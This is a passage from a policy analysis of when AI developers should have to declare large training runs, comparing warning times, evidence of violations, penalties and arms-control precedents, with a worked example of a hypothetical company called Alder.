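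A copy is also less useful without chips. A company needs a large cluster to serve a frontier model to millions of people or to run thousands of copies as automated researchers, and inspectors can look for that cluster. This helps, but perhaps not much, because a frontier model may be dangerous even when run at a small scale, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.

The premise also overstates the importance of the day a model is finished. That date is convenient for calculations, but some of the danger may come earlier, because developers save checkpoints throughout training and can copy those too. If an authority stops a 90-day run on day 80, the developer already has a model trained with almost nine-tenths of the planned compute.

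### How much warning a declaration leaves

The third premise depends on the length of the run and on how long inspectors take. Warning time is the time between a confirmed finding and the completion of the run:

warning time = completion day − (declaration day + days needed to check)

Day 0 is the start of training, so a declaration two weeks earlier falls on day −14. The table uses an assumed checking time of 30 days.

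| Declaration | Warning time, 90-day run | Warning time, 30-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Day −14 | 74 days | 14 days |
| Day 14 | 46 days | −14 days |
| Day 105 | −45 days | −105 days |

For example, if the developer declares a 90-day run on day 14, inspectors finish on day 44, with 46 days of training left. A negative figure means that inspectors finish after the run ends. Under a rule that only required a report on the past quarter, due two weeks after the quarter ended, a developer who started a run on 1 January would declare it on roughly day 105.

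The authority also needs time to respond, perhaps to get a court order or negotiate with another government. If it needs 30 days, the 90-day run leaves enough time when the developer declares it on day −14 or day 14, but not on day 105. The 30-day run leaves enough time only if the developer declares it at least 30 days before training begins.

All these inputs are illustrative. Erben and colleagues estimate that frontier runs may last up to six months, and a 180-day run declared on day 105 would leave 45 days, which is enough. The third premise is therefore right about declarations made after a run ends, but wrong about many made during a long run.

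The same calculation gives different warning times under the American and European rules. For a 90-day run that starts on 16 April without earlier planning, the proposed American filing would have arrived on day 90, giving a warning time of minus 30 days. The EU's two-week limit would leave 46 days.

Each day spent checking shortens the warning time by a day, just as a day's delay in declaring does. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can save time by looking for undeclared clusters while they check the reports on declared ones. If these tasks take 20 and 30 days, doing one after the other takes 50 days instead of 30. For the 90-day run declared on day 14, this would cut the warning time from 46 days to 26, which is less than the authority needs to respond.

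Declaring earlier also helps less than the formula suggests. Before training starts, inspectors can count chips and read the plan, but they cannot check a computation that has not happened. If they have to watch the chips at work for 30 days, a 90-day run leaves at most 60 days of verified warning, however early the developer declares it, and a 30-day run leaves none. Another government could still use the earlier notice to prepare for a more capable rival model, if it was willing to act on an unchecked plan.

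An authority might instead want its finding before the run crosses a threshold. A run on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation passes 10²⁶ FLOP on day 29. If the check takes 30 days, a declaration two weeks before the run starts would produce a finding on day 16, 13 days before the crossing, and a declaration on day 14 would produce one on day 44, 15 days too late. On a million chips, the run crosses the threshold on day 3, so even the earlier declaration would produce a finding 13 days too late.

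The response can sometimes be much faster than 30 days. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that an operator can cut power to every chip in a monitored facility from a single point. Switching off the chips might take minutes, so most of the response time would go on deciding whether to do it. Governments could shorten that decision by agreeing in advance what evidence justifies a pause.

### What an undeclared run proves

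The formula assumes a declaration. Inspectors who find an undeclared run must first decide whether the developer has broken the rules, which is harder when the rules allow late declaration. This second argument against late declaration does not depend on whether anyone can recall the model.

Suppose that the law lets a developer wait until 14 days after the start to declare a 90-day run. Inspectors look at the cluster on a random day during training. A law-abiding developer that waits until the last permitted day will not yet have declared the run with a probability of:

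14 ÷ 90 ≈ 16%

A violator who never declares will always be found without a declaration. Finding an undeclared run is therefore about six times as likely with a violator as with a law-abiding developer.

The probability that the developer is guilty also depends on how common violations are. If one developer in 20 is a violator, inspectors who looked at 20 such runs would expect to find the violator's run undeclared, along with about three of the 19 lawful ones. An authority that accused all four developers would be wrong about three of them. If half of all developers were violators, the chance that an undeclared run belonged to a violator would be 87%.

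The length of the reporting window relative to the run matters most. If the developer has to declare before training starts, any undeclared run is a violation. If it only has to declare after completion, finding an undeclared run during training proves nothing, because law-abiding developers won't have declared theirs yet either. With a 14-day window on a 30-day run, a violator's run is about twice as likely as a law-abiding developer's to be undeclared when it is found. Iran was in a similar position when Natanz came to light, because it could say that its declaration was not yet due.

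With a 14-day window, inspectors can find out fairly quickly whether an undeclared run is a violation. Chip records may show when the run began, and if that was more than 14 days ago, the developer has missed the deadline. If inspectors visit on a random day of a violator's 90-day run, there is an 84% chance that the deadline has already passed. Otherwise, they only have to wait until day 14, when 76 days of training remain. If the rule allowed declaration after completion, they would have to wait until the model was finished.

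Changing the burden of proof would not solve this. Baker explains that the IAEA can report a state when it cannot verify compliance, even without proving that the state diverted nuclear material. He finds that in practice the Agency appears to reserve such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence. An AI authority could apply a similar presumption to a developer that refused to admit inspectors, but it could hardly do so to one that had not yet declared a run because the legal deadline had not passed.

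Weak evidence can also damage the accuser. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to persuade many allies, who concluded they could not trust American evidence. Roberts adds that governments may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish a violator. A declaration deadline set after training is complete would give them an easy way to dispute it.

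Baker and colleagues suggest that authorities respond to ambiguous findings in steps, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. They could then require more intrusive monitoring, order a temporary pause of the cluster or impose a partial penalty. At 6 to 1, it seems reasonable to ask when the run began and to look at the records, but not to impose a penalty. These steps take time, so they work much better on day 20 of a 90-day run than on day 85.

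### Punishment after the fact

Supporters of later deadlines can reply that verification mainly prevents violations by making them unprofitable. Tax authorities, for example, cannot stop someone from filing a false return, but the prospect of an audit years later deters many people from doing so.

The strategist Fred Iklé, who later led the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, set out the condition for this in a study for the research organisation RAND. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. In its simplest form, the condition is:

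probability of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

Under the EU's AI Act, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined at most 3% of that, or €300 million. If the company expects a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine is €150 million, which would not deter it from hiding a run worth €200 million. The Commission could also restrict or withdraw the model, which might cost the company far more. Deterrence depends on whether the expected penalty exceeds the value of hiding the run, not on the date of detection, so a finding after training can deter as well as an earlier one if the penalty is still costly to the company.

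Whether it would hurt a state is less certain. Roberts returns to a 1961 article in which Iklé distinguished restoring the previous balance from punishing the cheat. If the injured state merely does what it would have done without the agreement, the cheat can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose two countries agree to train nothing above a threshold, one secretly exceeds it, and the other then resumes its own large runs. The cheat still has its model and its lead, so the other country would have to threaten something worse than resuming large runs to deter it.

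Iklé doubted that countries would carry out such threats. The injured country might put other policies ahead of responding to "an accomplished evasion", and the violator might expect to discourage, avoid or absorb the punishment. Late detection makes both problems worse, because by then the evasion is complete and the new model may help the violator resist.

Roberts, writing 40 years later, found that governments had better tools. He cites the American negotiator Robert Gallucci, who credited sanctions with helping to persuade North Korea's leaders to accept Washington's demands over their nuclear programme. North Korea still later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Roberts also observed that countries may do little about violations that do not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments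 showed little interest in Iraq's. Eight years passed between Syria's false chemical weapons declaration and the suspension of its voting rights.

The reply about deterrence is therefore persuasive for companies whose government can fine them or take their products off the market, but it is much weaker for a state that expects its new model to give it a lasting advantage. A treaty between rival states needs warning before training is complete more than a domestic reporting law does.

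### Evidence that outlasts the run

Inspectors can still verify a late declaration if the developer has had to keep its records since the first day of training. Baker points out that even false declarations are useful, because they force a cheat to tell a more detailed lie. For example, if a country reports how many missiles it has at each base, inspecting one base may be enough to expose a false report, whereas inspectors would need to know about many bases to expose a false national total.

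He gives an example from an IAEA investigation of Syria's nuclear programme, which was separate from its chemical weapons. Syria had bought large quantities of the mineral barite and told the Agency it was for hospital radiation therapy rooms. The shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the Agency suspected was a reactor. The Agency concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor there. Syria's explanation came too late to give any warning, since the building was already gone, but inspectors could still compare the explanation with other evidence.

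The authority can similarly check a late declaration of a training run against other records. If a developer claims to have used 20,000 chips for 60 days, and a cloud company's bills show 90 days, at least one of the figures is wrong. The authority can find this out after the run has ended, as long as both companies have kept their records.

Preserved records can also help verifiers check that declarations are complete. An undeclared run may be lawful during the reporting window, but if it is still undeclared after the deadline, traces of it are evidence of a violation, even if the developer finished the model months ago. A late deadline therefore delays the completeness check until it is no longer useful as a warning, but verifiers can still carry it out.

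Keeping these records conflicts somewhat with privacy. Baker and colleagues suggest that one way to protect sensitive data is to store it only briefly, perhaps for days. That might suit an authority that inspects continuously, but it would leave very little to check under a rule that allows declarations after training ends.

### When release is the point of danger

The conclusion also weakens if the authority is mainly concerned with a model's release. One rule that Baker and colleagues consider would let a developer deploy a powerful model widely only after an assessment found its risks manageable. For such a rule, the warning-time formula uses release instead of completion.

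Suppose that a 90-day run leads to a release on day 175. The developer declares the run on day 105, and inspectors take 30 days to check it:

175 − (105 + 30) = 40 days

The declaration was 45 days too late to give useful warning of the training, but it leaves 40 days before release, more than the 30 the authority needs. A law that regulates only release could therefore allow developers to declare after the training run.

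However, companies can use a model internally long before they release it. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors who examined only public products would miss large disinformation operations, cyberattacks and unsafe research. If the company in the example starts using its model internally on day 91, the warning comes 44 days after that use begins. The reply works only if internal use is harmless or another rule controls it.

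Daley notes that a finished model can gain new abilities by using more computing power on its reasoning. No declaration of the training run would give notice of those abilities.

### Early plans can be wrong

A deadline before training could also waste officials' time, because developers abandon some of their early plans. Officials could spend weeks preparing for a run that never starts.

An early declaration can also make it harder to judge correctness. If a developer declares a planned run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then carries out one of 6 × 10²⁶, inspectors have to decide whether the declaration was false or the plan changed. The dispute over Zapad 2017 was likewise about whether an early declaration was honest. With a late deadline, inspectors are instead unsure whether the developer should already have declared the run.

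This is a good reason to let developers correct their plans, but not to wait until the end of training, because even a rough estimate can show that a very large run will cross a threshold. Inaccurate forecasts can also be informative. Erben and colleagues mention a proposal to have developers predict, from early tests, how a model will perform after training. A regulator could compare the predictions with the results, and might impose further requirements on a developer that had badly misjudged its model.

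### Honest delay, lawful lateness and concealment

A developer may declare a training run late because it made a mistake, because the law allowed the delay, or because it was hiding the run. These cases undermine the purposes of verification in different ways.

| | Early warning | Basis for inspection | Record for accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest delay past the deadline | Shorter for that run | Intact if the evidence survives | Largely intact |
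| Lawful late deadline | Shorter or lost for every run that uses the full window | Weak until the deadline passes | Intact |
| Deliberate concealment | Lost unless somebody else finds the run | No declaration, or a false one | Missing or false |

Honest delay usually does the least harm. If a developer misreads the rules and declares a 90-day run on day 24 instead of day 14, the warning time falls from 46 days to 36, which is still enough for a 30-day response. Inspectors can check the declaration as usual, and the record shows it was ten days late. A ten-day delay would matter much more on a short run.

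A lawful late deadline does more damage to early warning because it affects every developer that uses the time allowed. Violators can also use it as an excuse until the reporting window closes. A developer that waits within the allowed time has done nothing wrong, so penalizing it would be unfair, and only changing the rule would help.

Concealment threatens all three purposes. An early deadline cannot prevent concealment, as Syria's chemical weapons declaration showed, but it can make a violation easier to prove once somebody has found the hidden activity.

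These kinds of lateness can be hard to tell apart from outside, as the dispute over Fordow showed. For a training run, the authority could ask whether the developer came forward before anyone discovered the run, whether its records were complete, and whether the developer had missed earlier deadlines.

Cloud companies and host governments can help too. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring them to report violations, which they are likely to notice before international inspectors do. A failure to report could then suggest complicity, though a cloud company might not have recognised what its customer was doing.

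The penalties for late declaration should be lighter than those for concealment. If an authority punished a ten-day delay as severely as concealment, a developer that had accidentally missed the deadline would have little reason to come forward.

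## Setting the trigger, the threshold and the reporting window together

The table compares the AI rules, the arms-control precedents and the proposals for AI.

| Regime | What is declared | Trigger | Threshold | Window | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed US rule, 2024 | Training runs and new clusters | The activity, or a plan for it within six months | 10²⁶ operations per run, 10²⁰ per second for clusters | Next quarterly filing date | Bureau of Industry and Security, mainly through written questions |
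| EU AI Act | Models | Crossing the threshold, or knowing that the model will | 10²⁵ FLOP in total | Two weeks | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | New or substantially modified models | Deployment | 10²⁶ operations | None: due by deployment | Anyone can read the report, but it need not state the compute |
| Original Code 3.1 | Design of a nuclear plant | Planned arrival of nuclear material | None | Normally 180 days before | IAEA inspectors |
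| Modified Code 3.1 | Design of a nuclear plant | Decision to build, or authorisation if earlier | None | At once | IAEA inspectors |
| Nuclear material accounts | Material received, shipped, produced or lost | The change, or the state's discovery of it | All material under the agreement | 30 days after the month ends | IAEA inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 2 | Forecast and actual production | The calendar year, or an added activity | 1 kg to 1 tonne | 60 days before the year, 5 days before an added activity, 90 days after the year | OPCW inspectors |
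| Vienna Document | Land exercises | Planned start | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days before, or at the start of a snap exercise | Observers from 13,000 troops, and a few short-notice inspections |
| New START, expired 2026 | Missiles and their movements | A change in the database, or departure from the factory | Every covered missile | 5 days after a change, 48 hours before departure | The other country's inspectors and satellites |
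| Shavit's scheme | Chip owners, and records of runs | Sale or inspection of a chip | Set by the agreement | On request | Inspectors who pick chips at random |
| Baker and colleagues' framework | Large clusters and their use | Left open | Left open | Left open | Monitors with six kinds of evidence |
| Daley's agreement | Large training runs | A plan to train | Left open | Before the start | A joint US–Chinese technical body |
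| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Training runs and clusters | A plan to train, or possession of a cluster | 10²² FLOP, or more than 16 H100s | Before the start, 120 days for existing clusters | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |

Most of these regimes call for some notice before the activity begins. Those that accept later reports, such as New START, mostly cover objects that inspectors can still find afterwards. The AI laws differ from the arms-control rules mainly in the last column. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the AI regimes it examines all rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to confirm them.

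### How each setting limits the others

An early trigger and a low threshold multiply each other's effect on the authority's workload. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that developers carry out 20 runs above 10²⁶ FLOP a year. If they declare each run when they commit the chips, the authority receives about 20 declarations. If they must declare six months earlier, and half of all plans fall through, it receives 40. If the threshold also drops to 10²⁵ FLOP and covers ten times as many runs, the authority receives 400, half of them for runs that never happen.

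Erben and colleagues would therefore base the threshold on the number of models a regulator can examine. They want it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising the EU's figure from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because the lower figure covers too many older ones. Anthropic recommends the opposite change for American law.

Both can be right if the law sets a higher threshold for inspection than for declaration, as the chemical weapons rules do. An AI law could ask for a one-page declaration above 10²⁵ FLOP and reserve inspections for runs above 10²⁶. This two-tier scheme is an inference from the chemical rules, and it works only if the declaration stays short.

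The threshold also affects how early a declaration can be useful. An estimate made six months ahead may be wrong by a factor of three, which matters mainly for runs close to the threshold. So a law could reasonably require early forecasts only for runs that developers expect to use at least three times the threshold.

These numbers all need regular revision. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or keeping it at a tenth of the largest known run. They warn that developers could influence a formula like the second by choosing when to disclose their largest runs. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately for security reasons, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Whoever revises the threshold should also revise the reporting window, because faster clusters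 weaken both.

### Days or a share of the compute

A developer with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation uses about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 14 days, and one with a million uses ten times as much. If the largest site keeps doubling in capacity every seven months, then in two years a 14-day window there will cover about 11 times as much computation as it does now. Lawmakers would have to cut the window to about 31 hours to keep that amount constant.

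A reporting window set as a share of planned compute scales with the length of the run. Assuming a steady speed, a developer that must declare before using 5% of the planned total has four and a half days on a 90-day run and about seven hours on a six-day run.

However, this kind of window is a poor choice for the first declaration. An inspector who finds an undeclared run can't tell whether the developer has passed the 5% mark without knowing the plan, which the missing declaration should have contained. A developer could also gain time by exaggerating its plan. If the window is set in days, inspectors need only the start date.

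The best combination is probably a fixed number of days before training for the first declaration and a share of the compute for later changes, because by then the authority has a declared plan from which to calculate the share. This too is an inference.

Some treaty proposals limit the speed of computing clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which set compute thresholds, with bans ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's proposal bans runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and processing speeds above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At that speed, a developer would need at least 116 days to reach the banned amount. Miotti's speed limit is ten times lower, which raises the minimum to more than three years.

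A speed limit guarantees some warning even if a developer declares nothing, as long as inspectors can find the cluster. But Aguirre's limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, half the size of Colossus in March 2025. Owners would have to divide or slow down existing clusters, which is too much for a reporting law to require.

### Five declarations for one training run

Alder is an imaginary company with 100,000 H100s. It plans to train a model for 90 days from 1 June 2027, using about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, under a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. On 10 July it decides to extend the run to 120 days. The sequence and dates in the table are inferences from the precedents named in the last column.

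| Stage | What Alder sends | What inspectors can check | What rivals could learn from a leak | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster inventory, every quarter | Sites, owners, chips and network links | The number of chips, against sales records | Total capacity, which outsiders can partly estimate already | New START's database, the draft treaty's register |
| Forecast, 1 March | Probable cluster and start month, 1–6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Whether the cluster could carry out the plan | That a large model is coming | The proposed US look-ahead, chemical forecasts |
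| Firm declaration, 18 May | Dates, chips, and two estimates of the compute | Whether the estimates agree and the chips are keeping records | The model's approximate cost and earliest release date | Erben and colleagues' first notification |
| Update, by 14 July | A new end date and a total of 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Whether chip records fit the revised plan | That training has gone unusually well or badly | Five-day notice of added chemical production |
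| Closing report, 13 October | The measured total and hashes of the training records | The total, against the declarations and a sample of the records | How efficiently Alder trains | Yearly chemical reports, Erben and colleagues' later notifications |

The update is due before Alder uses another 5% of the compute in its firm declaration, which takes four and a half days. Small changes need no update. Scher and colleagues usefully suggest that the authority approve a list of minor changes before training and that the developer report each one when it happens.

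The firm declaration matters most, because it gives warning before training and makes any undeclared run in progress a violation. It would delay companies that could otherwise switch a cluster to a new run overnight. A law could let them start five days after declaring, as the chemical rules do for added production, if they admit inspectors from the first day.

None of these stages would reveal a cluster that Alder left out of its inventory, so the authority would still need sales records, intelligence and reports from employees.

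### What to disclose, and to whom

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training, and to share details with governments where publication would be unsafe or commercially damaging. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) works out what this could mean and lists eight kinds of information that companies could share before training starts.

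| Information | Use to a government | Objection to publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Having evaluators ready | Rivals could adjust their release plans |
| Expected compute | Knowing whether the run will cross a threshold | It suggests costs and performance |
| Description of the training data | Anticipating particular dangers, such as biological ones | Exclusive data are valuable, and disclosure may invite copyright claims |
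| Expected capabilities and risks | Preparing for the model | It suggests performance and costs |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Knowing that the company would notice surprises | Details could expose security weaknesses |
| Cluster location, owner, energy source and capacity | Knowing where large runs take place | It suggests costs and may attract cyberattacks |
| Security measures | Protecting the run from theft and sabotage | Details would help attackers |
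| Evaluators, with their resources and time | Judging how thorough the tests will be | Few, since companies name them after training anyway |

Belfield does not assign each item to one recipient. For commercially sensitive items, he wants governments and companies to weigh the harm of disclosure against the public benefit. Schools and job centres, for instance, could prepare for a new model if they knew when to expect it. For security, he would have the company give the details to its home government and tell the public only that its protection is sufficient. He adds that disclosure to the public or a government should not raise competition-law concerns, but private exchanges between selected competitors might.

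Belfield expects little extra paperwork, because a company must already know when, where and how it will train. This is persuasive for dates, chips and compute, but less so for expected capabilities, which developers can't predict reliably. Belfield acknowledges this when he asks how they will watch for surprises.

Belfield also suggests checking whether the dates, compute, dataset size and expected capability are roughly consistent with each other. A mismatch would give officials a reason to ask questions, but all four figures come from the developer. The cluster's location is more useful for verification, because inspectors can go there. Belfield thinks secrecy about location will matter less as clusters grow, since a cluster drawing a gigawatt would make economic sense only for frontier training. That seems too confident, because companies can divide a large site between training and serving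 customers.

Alder could sensibly publish the names of its evaluators and a statement about its security, and give everything else only to its own government. If a treaty required that government to inform others, it could pass on the start month and a broad range for the compute used, much as governments declare Schedule 3 chemicals in ranges. Belfield's paper supports most of the split between what Alder publishes and what it tells its own government. The rule for foreign governments is an inference from the chemical case, and its drawback is that a foreign inspector given only a range could not detect a modest understatement.

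### Cases that do not fit one planned run

For a developer that updates one model continuously, Erben and colleagues would start the duty when the developer commits to a programme that should cross the threshold within a set period. Twelve months seems workable, though that figure is an inference. A company that used 10²⁵ FLOP a month on the same model would then have to declare 1.2 × 10²⁶, even though no single quarter came near the threshold. It would update the forecast every quarter and file a closing report every year. This would require a lot of routine reporting about ordinary product updates, and forecasts for the later months would be little better than guesses.

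Large post-training needs its own threshold, because a developer can greatly improve a model that it or somebody else has already declared. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a fixed threshold, covering fine-tuning above 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The EU guidelines use a proportion instead. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

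The proportion is a reasonable way to assign responsibility but a poor trigger for a declaration. If the original run used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, another company could spend almost 10²⁶ on changes without having to declare them. A fixed amount would be a better trigger. Scher and colleagues would ban post-training at a tenth of the compute at which they would ban new runs, and the same ratio would give a trigger of 10²⁵ FLOP under a law with a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer would have to declare any post-training above that amount if the model's total exceeded 10²⁶. Because 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in three days, the developer would have to declare the post-training before starting it. The rule would produce more declarations on shorter notice, and it would still miss small changes that make a model much more dangerous.

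For runs spread over several sites or firms, the authority has to add up the parts. If three companies each contribute 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to one model, none reaches 10²⁶ alone, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues' rule for successive providers could be extended so that the company that will hold the finished weights declares the total and obtains an identifying number for the run. Each cluster operator would then report its share directly to the authority under that number. The idea of numbering runs comes from New START's missile identifiers.

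With direct reporting, the partners need not show one another their accounts, although the lead company must know enough to estimate the total. The authority also gets three reports to compare with the lead company's figure. The main drawback is legal, because an operator in another country might have no duty to report, or local law might forbid it to share a customer's records.

A developer may also exceed its forecast without planning to. It might expect to use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, find that the model is still improving, and continue past the threshold of 10²⁶. An alarm at 90% of the threshold would leave almost three days before the crossing on 100,000 H100s, but only about seven hours on a million. A safer rule would require a brief notice before any run expected to use more than half the threshold, and a full declaration as soon as the developer decides to exceed it, but the authority would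 then receive many notices about runs that never cross the threshold.

Whether training should stop in the meantime depends on the purpose of the law. The draft treaty requires a government that discovers a run above the permitted limits to report it and halt it until the technical body approves. A halt is appropriate where the law forbids the run itself. It would be excessive under a reporting law, since 100,000 idle chips cost about $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, and that cost would give developers a strong reason to avoid noticing that they had crossed the threshold.

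### Penalties that reward coming forward

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that authorities should halt training runs that break rules such as the requirement to give advance notice. The responsible laboratories and data centres might then face sanctions according to their culpability. He would also let only companies that accept oversight accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. The threat of losing chips could deter a company that regards fines as a business expense. But halting every late-declared run seems too severe, because the lost time could cost an honest developer more than any sensible fine. Authorities should probably keep that power for runs with missing records or signs of concealment.

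Under a flat fine, a developer that has missed the deadline owes the same amount whether it declares today or in two months. A fine that grows with the compute used before the declaration gives the developer a reason to declare sooner, and it grows more quickly on faster clusters. The following scale is an inference, and its rates are illustrative.

Suppose Alder forgets its firm declaration, starts the 90-day run and comes forward on day 10. It has used chip time worth $48 million, so at a rate of 10% it pays $4.8 million. On day 80 it would pay about $38 million. If it hides the run and is caught, the fine equals the full cost of the chip time, $432 million. On day 80, Alder therefore expects to save money by declaring only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above about 9%. The scale works only if inspections and other sources make discovery reasonably likely.

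The authority could waive the fine in the mildest cases. The proposed US rule, as published in the Federal Register, gave companies 14 days to resubmit an incomplete filing. A developer that corrects an honest error before anyone asks, with its records intact, deserves similar leniency, but a company that needed it every quarter would have to lose it. Fines for cloud companies should depend on what they knew. A cloud company that helped hide a customer's training run should pay as much as the customer, while one that the customer deceived should pay nothing.

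An authority should treat forecasts more leniently than firm declarations. If it could fine Alder for a wrong March estimate, Alder would give a range so wide that no result could contradict it. In its closing report, Alder should have to explain a large difference between the estimate and the result, but it should face a fine only if it knew in March that the estimate was false.
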